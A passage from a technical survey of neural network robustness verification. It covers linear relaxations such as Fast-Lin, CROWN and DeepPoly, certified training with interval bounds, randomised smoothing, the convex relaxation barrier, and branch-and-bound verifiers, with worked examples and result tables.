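Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made the same choice in Fast-Lin, which *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* derives directly from upper and lower lines. They noticed that their calculation of l and u was the same as Wong and Kolter's, although their reasoning was entirely different. Parallel lines save computation because the coefficients of x are then identical in the upper and lower bounds. CROWN's separate slopes require more computation but give tighter bounds.

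DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in the paper with the two-input example, came from abstract interpretation. It stores an interval, one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each neuron. Keeping both of the triangle's lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, would be tighter, but each substitution could then use either edge, and the number of constraints could grow rapidly. DeepPoly keeps only the edge that encloses the smaller area. CROWN uses the same rule except in a tie, when DeepPoly chooses slope 0. For the toy network, DeepPoly's rule gives [0, 2] and CROWN's gives [0, 1].

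The extra freedom can reduce the area of the relaxation. With parallel lines, the strip has area −lu, twice that of the triangle. With the better of the two edges, the area is (u − l)/2 times the smaller of u and −l, which is never larger than the strip's area. For l = −1 and u = 3, the areas are 3 for parallel lines, 2 for DeepPoly and CROWN, and 1.5 for the triangle.

In the full two-input example, DeepPoly's intervals for the two output scores are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. They overlap, so they don't prove that the first score is always higher. But the first score equals the second plus a non-negative number plus 1, so back-substituting the difference between the two scores gives it a lower bound of 1.

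DeepPoly could also certify robustness to some changes that do not fit in a small norm ball, such as rotations. A single box of pixel values enclosing all rotations of an image up to some angle would have been too loose, so Singh and colleagues divided the angles into small ranges, enclosed the rotated images for each range in a separate box, and verified each box.

### Lines around tanh and the sigmoid

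Wong and Kolter's method and Fast-Lin work only for ReLU networks. CROWN's backward pass works for any σ that has a straight line above it and another below it between l and u, and Zhang and colleagues give rules for tanh, the sigmoid and the arctangent. All three curves bend upward to the left of zero and downward to the right, which leaves three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the lower line joins the two endpoints of the curve, and the upper line is a tangent at any point in between.
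- If u ≤ 0, it is the other way round: the upper line joins the endpoints, and the lower line is a tangent.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve at some point d ≤ 0. A binary search finds each d. If the upper line would touch the curve only beyond u, or the lower line only before l, the line through both endpoints takes its place.

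For tanh between −1 and 1, CROWN's upper line touches the curve at about 0.46. Both CROWN lines have a slope of about 0.82, and the vertical distance between them is about 0.11. DeepZ also uses parallel lines for tanh, but it requires the neuron's output interval to be exactly [tanh(l), tanh(u)], so its lines have a slope of only 0.42 and are 0.68 apart. CROWN's upper line reaches 0.87 at the right end, where tanh is only 0.76, but it follows the curve much more closely, which matters when the errors of many neurons add up.

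### How tight and how fast the bounds were

Weng and colleagues measured the largest radius that each method could certify, averaged over 100 images of digits with one randomly chosen rival class per image. The table shows the results for p = ∞, with times for a single processor core. The last column gives the size of the smallest adversarial change that an attack found, which is an upper bound on the true minimum.

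| Layers × neurons per layer | Fast-Lin | Linear program | Exact minimum | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 × 20 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.031 in 0.16 s | 0.034 in 21 s | – | 0.129 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.022 in 1.1 s | 0.024 in 53 s | – | 0.148 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.008 in 2.3 s | – | – | 0.130 |

On the two small networks, Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, which computed the exact radii, but Fast-Lin's certified radii were only between a third and two fifths of the exact ones. Most of this gap comes from the triangle relaxation rather than Fast-Lin's shortcuts. For the network with three layers of 20 neurons, solving linear programs for every neuron raised the average certified radius only from 0.023 to 0.025, compared with an exact average of 0.068.

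The bounds also get looser with depth. The perturbations found by the attack are about four times as large as Fast-Lin's bound for the two-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, seven times for three layers, and sixteen times for four. No exact values are available for these networks, so some of the gap may be due to the attack missing smaller perturbations.

CROWN's choice of slopes gave larger certified radii than Fast-Lin but took longer to compute. For the four-layer network, Zhang and colleagues report an average radius 21% larger, in 3.6 seconds instead of 1.5. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the gain was 26%, in 17 seconds instead of 9. But the certified radius there was only 0.0017. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step in an 8-bit image is 0.0039, so this certificate doesn't cover even the smallest possible change to a pixel.

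Tanh and the sigmoid added about 20% or 30% to the run time. For three-layer digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.026 with ReLU, 0.021 with the sigmoid and 0.012 with tanh. The networks had different weights, so these figures depend on each network's own robustness as well as the quality of the bounds.

Such bounds were too loose for conventionally trained networks at the radii researchers cared about. Wong and Kolter could not certify a single test image for one such network, a digit classifier, at ε = 0.1. Projected gradient descent fooled that network on about 82% of the images, so the true share of robust images was between 0 and 18%. The gap was similar for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons that recognises human activities from sensor data. At ε = 0.05, the attack caused errors on 64% of the inputs, and the bound could not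 rule out errors on 82%.

Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the size of the smallest adversarial change, measured in the ℓ1 norm, to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons this factor is about 9. The result concerns the worst case over all networks, so fast bounds can still be tight on particular ones.

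### From layers to computation graphs

The early programs handled only a few kinds of network. Fast-Lin, for instance, was written for plain feedforward networks, and each new design required a new derivation. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a software library that removed this restriction. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the paper's general name for methods like CROWN. The library works on a computation graph, a diagram with one node for each elementary operation and arrows showing where each result goes. Any network can be represented this way, and Xu and colleagues applied the method to designs that earlier tools did not support, including the Transformer.

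The algorithm, as Li and colleagues describe it in their 2026 tutorial, starts at the output node with a coefficient of 1 and works backward. At each node, it replaces the operation with its upper or lower linear bound, depending on the sign of the coefficient, and passes new coefficients to the node's inputs. If several later nodes use the same value, the algorithm adds up their contributions before going further back. A single pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

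The nodes do not have to belong to a neural network. An operation needs only a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound over a known range. Li and colleagues bound the sine with chords and tangents, much as Zhang and colleagues do for tanh. For a product xy with x ≥ lₓ and y ≥ l_y, the two differences x − lₓ and y − l_y cannot be negative, so neither can their product. Multiplying it out gives

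xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y,

which is linear in x and y. The error of this bound is (x − lₓ)(y − l_y), which is at most the width of x's range times the width of y's. Halving both ranges therefore reduces the largest error to a quarter.

A plant's equations of motion consist of sines, products and similar operations. The expression for a controlled system's next state, f(x, π(x)), is therefore another computation graph, with the controller as one part. The state x enters this graph twice, once through the controller and once directly through the plant.

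Suppose the next state is x + π(x), where the controller computes π(x) = −0.5x and x lies between −1 and 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives [−1, 1] for x and [−0.5, 0.5] for π(x), so the bound on the next state is [−1.5, 1.5]. The backward pass adds the coefficients 1 and −0.5 to get 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With separate bounds, the set of states appears to grow by half at each step, although the controller halves it.

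This way of handling the plant still has a weakness. LiRPA relaxes only a fixed library of elementary operations and composes the results, as *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) points out. If an equation of motion combines several state variables in one nonlinear term, LiRPA bounds that term piece by piece rather than relaxing it as a whole.

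## From 2018: training classifiers to have provable robustness

The fast bounds of 2018 proved little about ordinary networks, so researchers could either look for tighter bounds or change the network. Certified training changes the network by including the bound in the training loss, so that gradient descent optimizes the weights for both accuracy and ease of certification.

### The ordinary loss on worst-case scores

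Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, whereas certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set. For each rival class j, let mⱼ be the correct class's score minus the rival's. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on these margins:

L = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)).

This loss rises whenever a margin shrinks. If a relaxation supplies a lower bound m′ⱼ on each margin, then

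L_ver = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−m′ⱼ))

is at least as large as the loss at any input in the set. Wong and Kolter proved the same for other common losses. Standard training software can minimise L_ver, because it can differentiate every step of the bound. If L_ver falls below ln 2, or about 0.69, every exponential in the sum is below 1 and every margin is positive, so the loss itself certifies that training image.

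*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains why it is safer to train a network to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss than the loss found by an attack. When an attack fails to find the worst perturbation, it underestimates the worst-case loss, so training can produce networks that resist only that attack. Minimizing an upper bound tends to steer training away from networks that are hard to bound, because a loose bound overestimates their loss.

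Wong and Kolter's bound had certified none of the test images for an ordinary digit classifier at ε = 0.1. For one trained on L_ver, only 5.82% of the images were misclassified or lacked a certificate, and projected gradient descent caused errors on 4.11%. The error on unaltered images rose from 1.07% to 1.80%. It rose more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, from 9.4% to 21.7%. Training the digit classifier took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as normal.

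Raghunathan and colleagues developed a different bound at the same time, for networks with one hidden layer. Changing each pixel by at most ε can raise a wrong class's lead over the correct class by at most ε times the largest sum of the lead's absolute partial derivatives anywhere in the ball. To bound that sum, they let the derivative of each neuron's σ be any number from 0 to 1. Maximising the sum is still hard, so they bound the maximum from above with a semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices without negative eigenvalues. This bound depends only on the weights, so one calculation per pair of classes applies to every image, and training can use the bound as a penalty. Their digit classifier had an ordinary error of 4.2% and a guarantee that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Wong and Kolter's much lower certified error came from a deeper network. On networks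 as small as Raghunathan and colleagues used, Wong and Kolter's method gave a lower certified error but a higher ordinary error.

### Training with intervals

Despite IBP's loose bounds on ordinary networks, Gowal and colleagues could train with it successfully by introducing it gradually. Their loss is a mixture,

κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_ver,

with L_ver computed from intervals. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and then slowly lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target. Without the gradual increase in ε, training was unstable.

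One pass through the digit data took 3.5 seconds with a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. The best certified error also fell, from 19.3% to 8.05% on digits at ε = 0.3 and from 78.2% to 68.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 (eight brightness steps out of 255). The linear bounds from Wong and Kolter's line of work remained better only on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

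Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on 1,000-class ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 they certified 6.1% of the images, while random guessing would classify 0.1% correctly. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 16%, compared with 51% after normal training.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether tighter relaxations, which certify more images on any fixed network, are also better for training. They trained the same digit classifier with five relaxations at ε = 0.3, using each one for both training and certification. The tightness score in the table was measured on an ordinary network, and a higher score means that the relaxation certifies more images over a range of radii.

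| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training | Loss continuous? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Low |
| IBP for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | High |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | High |

hBox keeps exact linear expressions for stable neurons and uses intervals for unstable ones, so it is never looser than IBP. With a perfect optimiser, it could therefore not end up with a worse result. The fault must lie in how gradient descent copes with the loss, and the last two columns give the explanation that Jovanović and colleagues propose.

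A discontinuous loss can jump when a weight changes slightly. Their example is the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN chooses the lower line of the ReLU by whether more of the interval [w − 1, w + 1] lies below or above zero. For w just below 0, it chooses the flat line and gets the exact lower bound of 1. For w just above 0, it chooses the line with slope 1, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient just below 0 is zero, so it doesn't reflect the nearby drop, and a large network has many such neurons.

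Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose training shifts the first layer's weights by δ in some direction. IBP only adds, scales and applies ReLU, so its bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN also multiply by u/(u − l), where δ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Further layers combine these fractions, so the final bound is a ratio of two high-degree polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the degree can reach 60,000 according to a formula Jovanović and colleagues derive, compared with 1 for IBP. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

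The table fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because the five relaxations differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues isolated the effect of the jumps in a more direct experiment. They first loosened IBP by extending every interval before a ReLU by 1.5 at both ends, and the trained network reached 77.3%. They then let the extension jump between 0 and 1.5 as the weights changed, which is never looser than the fixed extension. With few jumps, the result improved to 79.6%. With jumps 1,000 times as frequent, it fell to 11.3%, about what a network gets by giving the same answer for every image. So tightness does help, but enough jumps can ruin training.

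The evidence on sensitivity is less direct. DeepZ has a continuous loss and still did badly, which suggests that jumps in the loss are not the only cause of poor results. Modifying a relaxation to improve one property usually made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

### What interval-friendly networks can compute

Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks certified with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, as Jovanović and colleagues summarise the theorem. Requiring tight interval bounds therefore doesn't limit networks to simple functions, which would have left little reason to pursue intervals.

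The toy network from earlier shows how this is possible. Interval bounds gave ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) a range of [−1, 2] for x between −1 and 1, although its true range is [0, 1]. On the same inputs, the network 1 − ReLU(−x) computes exactly the same function. Since −x lies in [−1, 1], its ReLU lies in [0, 1], and so does the output, which makes the interval bound exact. The first bound was loose because of how the first network computed the function. Certified training searches for weights that, like those of the second network, give tight bounds.

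The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of practical size is enough, or that training will find it. In 2021, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any radius below 1, there are sets of points spaced 2 apart that no network with one hidden layer can classify with robustness provable by intervals, although balls of that radius around the points don't overlap.

Tighter relaxations also have limits if they treat each neuron separately. For example, the larger of two inputs x and y between 0 and 1 can be written as x + ReLU(y − x). The triangle relaxation gives this an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues later proved that no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers gets exact bounds on every box from a single-neuron relaxation, so rewriting the network cannot fully solve this problem. This result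 does not contradict the theorem of 2020, because approximation is still possible.

### Mixing certified and adversarial losses

Later methods kept the intervals but weakened their hold on training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods. The main steps were these:

- **CROWN-IBP (2020)** uses intervals for the hidden layers and one CROWN pass for the output. This avoids a backward pass for every hidden neuron. During training it shifts gradually from these tighter bounds to pure IBP, so the tighter bounds help at the start and the smoother loss takes over later.
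- **SABR (2023)** runs an attack first and then applies IBP to a small box around the result. The box is a fraction τ of the size of the full perturbation set. Smaller boxes produce narrower intervals, which restrict the network less.
- **MTL-IBP (2024)** computes both losses and mixes them, α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv, where L_adv is the loss at the input found by an attack. With α = 1 this is IBP training, and with α = 0 it is adversarial training.

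The losses of SABR and MTL-IBP are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low loss does not prove robustness. The guarantee must come from running a sound verifier on the trained network, which moves work from training to verification. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained SABR's CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 with its published settings. CROWN alone certified 46% of the test images, whereas the original publication had reported 63% with a complete verifier. For a network trained with plain IBP, CROWN alone matched the published figure for IBP.

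Kaulen and colleagues also used an automatic search to choose new settings for all four methods. Each cell of the table gives standard accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, followed by certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. The published IBP figures come from an improved version of the method from 2021.

| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned |
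|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.6 / 35.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 76.8 / 59.9 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 55.1 / 33.8 |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.0 / 64.0 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 55.3 / 34.5 |

At 2/255, the newer losses greatly improved both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, the four methods are within two points of each other in certified accuracy, and better tuning mostly improved standard accuracy. Some of CROWN-IBP's improvement comes from a newer network design rather than tuning.

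All of these figures are somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Kaulen contributed six networks trained with MTL-IBP to the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10.

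| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

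Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 were still undecided at the time limit. They matter most for the wide network at 2/255, whose true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. The normal network's lies between 66.0% and 72.6%, so current verifiers can't determine which of the two is more robust.

At 8/255 a better verifier would change very little, because the normal network would reach only 36.8% even if every undecided image turned out to be robust. The problem is the network, which misclassifies 43% of the unaltered images. The IBP network of Gowal and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 32.0% at this radius in 2018, and eight years of work have added only about 3.5 points. Over the same period, certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 50.0% to 66.0%.

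Adversarially trained networks do far better against known attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in the ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A March 2026 snapshot in *Auto-ART* (2026) includes a network with 88.74% standard accuracy and 66.10% accuracy under attack. A deeper network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

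The two accuracies are not directly comparable, since 66.10% is an upper limit on the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy and 35.49% is a lower limit on the certified network's. But unknown attacks would have to succeed on another 30% of all test images to bring the first figure down to the second. The largest gap that Tjeng and colleagues found between an attack and the exact answer was ten points, on a small digit classifier. On this evidence the adversarially trained network is probably more robust, but no one can prove it. Certified training currently provides a proof but produces a much worse classifier.

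### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids this price in part by proving something about a different classifier. It takes any network, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and asks which class the network returns most often. That class is the smoothed classifier's answer. Suppose the network returns it with probability p, where p is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

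R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The formula for R comes from the worst case. Among all networks with the same p, the most fragile has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. If the boundary is at distance a from the image, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(a/σ). Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary lowers this probability to Φ((a − d)/σ), which stays above one half until d = a. Solving p = Φ(a/σ) for a gives R.

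The formula does not involve the network's layers, so there is no relaxation that could become looser with depth. Smoothing only requires running the network, so it works the same way on a small digit classifier as on VGG-16, the 138-million-parameter image classifier in the 2026 competition. Jovanović and colleagues therefore describe smoothing as more scalable than convex relaxations, and this is a decisive advantage for large image classifiers.

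They also note that its guarantee is only probabilistic and that every prediction takes extra computation. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so one estimates it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same class, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 2.5σ. If 100,000 copies all give the same class, the radius grows only to about 3.8σ. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sampling was misleading and the certificate is wrong, not the chance that an attack succeeds.

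The noise lowers accuracy because the network has to recognise pictures through it. The loss becomes severe if the perturbation set is a box. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, the corners of the box with ε = 8/255 are at a Euclidean distance of (8/255)·√3072, or 1.74. Covering them with 100,000 samples requires a σ of at least 0.46 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which obscures most of the picture. At ε = 2/255, a σ of 0.11 is enough. Smoothing therefore works best for Euclidean balls and large networks, while relaxations suit small boxes and tasks that need quick answers and proofs that hold without exception.

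### What an ε-ball certificate covers

A certificate rules out every attack within a ball around one image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Each new image needs its own proof, so a certified accuracy of 66% means that the proof succeeded for 66% of the test images.

Wong and Kolter show how to use such proofs after deployment, when the right label is unknown. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius ε around the input image. If it succeeds, the image cannot be an adversarial example made by changing a correctly classified image by at most ε. Otherwise, the system raises an alarm. This catches every such adversarial example but also flags some harmless images. It can miss ordinary mistakes, since a network can give the same wrong answer throughout a ball.

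Real attackers can make changes that fall outside the ball. Wong and Kolter cite specially made glasses that fooled face recognition software, and simple rotations and shifts that fooled image classifiers. Enlarging ε until the ball contains such changes doesn't work. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, the ball around every picture contains the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier could be robust around pictures of two different classes.

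The better remedy is to describe the expected changes directly. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark that puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generator takes an image and a few numbers that describe how to distort it, and the verifier bounds the combined output of the two networks for all values of those numbers in a small ball. The proof covers realistic distortions such as shearing, but only those that the generator can produce.

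In another benchmark, MetaRoom, a robot's camera moves slightly while the robot identifies objects indoors. Its designers project a detailed 3D scan of the room for each camera position and enclose the resulting pixel values in a box. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, so a certificate covers far less motion than a robot makes when it drives through the room.

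## From 2019: the limit of neuron-by-neuron relaxation and the return of search

Certified training deals with loose bounds by changing the network. For ordinarily trained networks, the 2018 bounds still proved very little, and there were two possible reasons. The shortcuts that fast methods take to avoid solving a linear program might lose most of the precision. Or the triangle around each ReLU might itself be too loose, in which case calculating with triangles more precisely would not help much.

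### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues settled the question in 2019. They first showed that the fast methods all give lower bounds on the minimum of the same convex problem, in which each neuron is replaced by its own tightest convex relaxation. For ReLU networks, this problem is the linear program with triangles. They then solved it exactly, using two linear programs per hidden neuron, layer by layer, to find the best possible l and u, and more linear programs for the output. No method that relaxes each neuron separately can give a better bound. Their experiments covered digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, some trained normally and some robustly, and took more than 22 CPU-years.

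Solving the relaxation exactly gave bounds not much better than the fast ones, and a large gap to the results of projected gradient descent remained. Adversarial examples that the attack missed could account for some of this gap, but Weng and colleagues had already found, on networks small enough to verify exactly, that most of the gap came from the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

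The barrier exists because the relaxation ignores how neurons vary together. The two-input network used earlier to explain back-substitution shows how. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and its hidden neurons are

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, and h₂ = ReLU(z₂) with z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2, but the triangles allow 3. At the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ both equal 1, so both neurons output 1. Each triangle stretches from −2 to 2 and at that point allows an output of up to 1.5.

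A triangle contains every average of points on the ReLU's graph. For example, (1, 1.5) is an average of (2, 2) and (−2, 0), with weights of three quarters and one quarter. But z₁ = 2 occurs only at the input (1, 1), where z₂ is 0, so the inputs that put the first neuron at the top of its triangle make the second neuron output 0. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately cannot represent this dependence, so it lets both reach the top at once.

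### Semidefinite relaxations

One way past the barrier is to describe the ReLU with products instead of straight lines. The conditions

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0

describe it exactly, because the product is zero only if h = 0 or h = z. Products of unknowns make a problem non-convex, but there is a standard way to relax them. Put the number 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs into one long vector v, and let the matrix M hold the product of every pair of entries, so that M = vvᵀ. All the conditions on the ReLUs are linear in the entries of M. The hard part is requiring M to have the form vvᵀ, and the relaxation replaces this with the weaker requirement that M has no negative eigenvalues. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex. Since M contains the product h₁h₂, the program restricts how the two neurons can vary together.

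In the example, let s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Adding the two equations hᵢ² = hᵢzᵢ and rearranging gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

So s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and this is the semidefinite program's optimum. The program removes more than half of the triangles' error but does not reach the true maximum of 2.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, tried this on an adversarially trained digit classifier at ε = 0.1. Projected gradient descent caused errors on 9% of the images. The linear program could not certify any image, while the semidefinite program certified all but 18%. DeepSDP, which Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas introduced in 2019, extends the idea to other nonlinear functions, such as tanh. It also adds conditions on pairs of neurons. For example, the slope between any two points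 on a ReLU's graph is between 0 and 1, so any two neurons satisfy

(h₁ − h₂)·((z₁ − z₂) − (h₁ − h₂)) ≥ 0.

The drawback is the size of M. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 4,804 ReLUs, like those that Tjeng and colleagues verified exactly, M has 5,589 rows and about 31 million entries. A general-purpose solver has to factorise matrices of this size repeatedly, and each factorisation takes tens of billions of multiplications. Semidefinite programs have therefore remained a method for small networks, including the small controllers to which Reach-SDP later applied them.

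### Constraints on several neurons at once

A cheaper option is to keep the linear program and add constraints that involve several neurons. For the two neurons in the example, every input satisfies

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 1 + x₁.

Adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives only the bound 2 + x₁. The new constraint is 1 lower everywhere, which reduces the maximum to exactly 2.

Checking the constraint takes four cases. If both neurons are active, it requires z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which is true because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. If only the first is active, it requires z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2, which is true because z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂. The other two cases are similar. With k neurons there are 2ᵏ cases, so the method is practical only for small groups.

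Singh and colleagues built kPoly on such constraints in 2019. It forms small groups of neurons in the same layer and computes the convex hull of each group's joint behaviour. PRIMA (2022) replaced the exact hulls with much faster approximations and extended the method to smooth functions. Both methods add constraints throughout the network, which makes the linear program larger.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, tried adding multi-neuron constraints for only a few neurons. Their method computes ordinary DeepPoly bounds, scores the unstable neurons by how much they seem to loosen the output bound, and picks two or three from a single layer. It then bounds sums and differences of these neurons' outputs. For each sum or difference, it calculates a separate bound for every combination of active and inactive states and keeps the loosest,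 which holds in every case. A linear program then tightens l and u throughout the network. The method stops at three neurons because the number of sums and differences to bound grows quickly, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

They built this into the established verifier Marabou, but only for the first round of bounds. On 344 robustness questions about small digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours each, Marabou solved 202 with DeepPoly alone and 301 with a few joint constraints added. With the full set, which covers nearly all unstable neurons, it solved only 94, mainly because it ran out of time. The difference was greatest on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where Marabou solved 33 of 100 questions with DeepPoly, 98 with a few joint constraints and none with the full set. But on a network that contains multiplications, it solved all 36 questions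 with the full set and 29 with only a few constraints, so the extra constraints help if there is time to compute them.

### Slopes chosen by gradient ascent

Another line of work kept the triangles and made them quicker to use. CROWN sets the slope α of each lower line by a fixed rule, although any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead optimised the slopes with a method called α-CROWN. At each step, it computes the bound and its gradient with respect to every α, then moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound.

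For the first toy network, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), CROWN's upper bound was 2 − α. Its derivative with respect to α is −1, so gradient steps push α up to 1, where the bound is exact. For −ReLU(x), the upper bound was α, and the same steps push α down to 0. The optimiser can stop at any time, because every set of slopes it tries gives a sound bound.

With l and u fixed, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. This follows from the duality that Wong and Kolter used, in which the slopes are the dual's free variables and the best dual value equals the original minimum. α-CROWN can therefore approach the linear program's bound using only repeated backward passes, which run well on a graphics processor.

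α-CROWN can even give tighter bounds than that linear program, because l and u also depend on the slopes. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a second-layer neuron receives z = −ReLU(x). CROWN's rule sets the first-layer slope α to 1, which gives the neuron the bounds l = −1 and u = 1. With these bounds fixed, the linear program allows the neuron's output to reach 0.5. If α-CROWN optimises the first-layer slope as well, u falls to 0. The neuron is then always inactive, so its output is exactly 0 and it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

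None of this breaks the barrier, because optimised slopes can at most match the result of Salman and colleagues, who had already given every neuron the best l and u that triangles allow. In the two-input example, the upper bound on h₁ + h₂ uses only the upper edges of the triangles, so there is no slope to optimise and the bound stays at 3.

### Splitting neurons

The remaining way past the barrier was the kind of search that Reluplex and Planet had used in 2017. Splitting an unstable ReLU into an active and an inactive case makes it linear in each. In 2018 Bunel and colleagues described the existing exact verifiers as forms of branch and bound. Such a verifier bounds the problem, splits it if the bound is negative, bounds each part, and discards every part with a positive bound.

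Splitting both neurons of the two-input example gives four cases, in which h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. None can exceed 2, so the bound is exact. Splitting only the first neuron is not enough, because in its active case the second neuron's triangle still allows a total of 3.

Thirty unstable neurons could give about a billion cases. In practice a verifier discards most of them early, and tighter bounds let it discard them earlier. Bounds from a linear program were tight but slow. CROWN was fast, but its last step minimises over a norm ball and cannot account for the condition z ≥ 0. Each z is a weighted sum of many inputs or neurons, so the points in the ball that satisfy the condition do not form a smaller ball.

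β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, solves this with one extra number per split. Suppose the current case assumes that z ≥ 0, and the aim is a lower bound on c. For any β ≥ 0, the product βz is not negative in this case, so

c ≥ c − βz.

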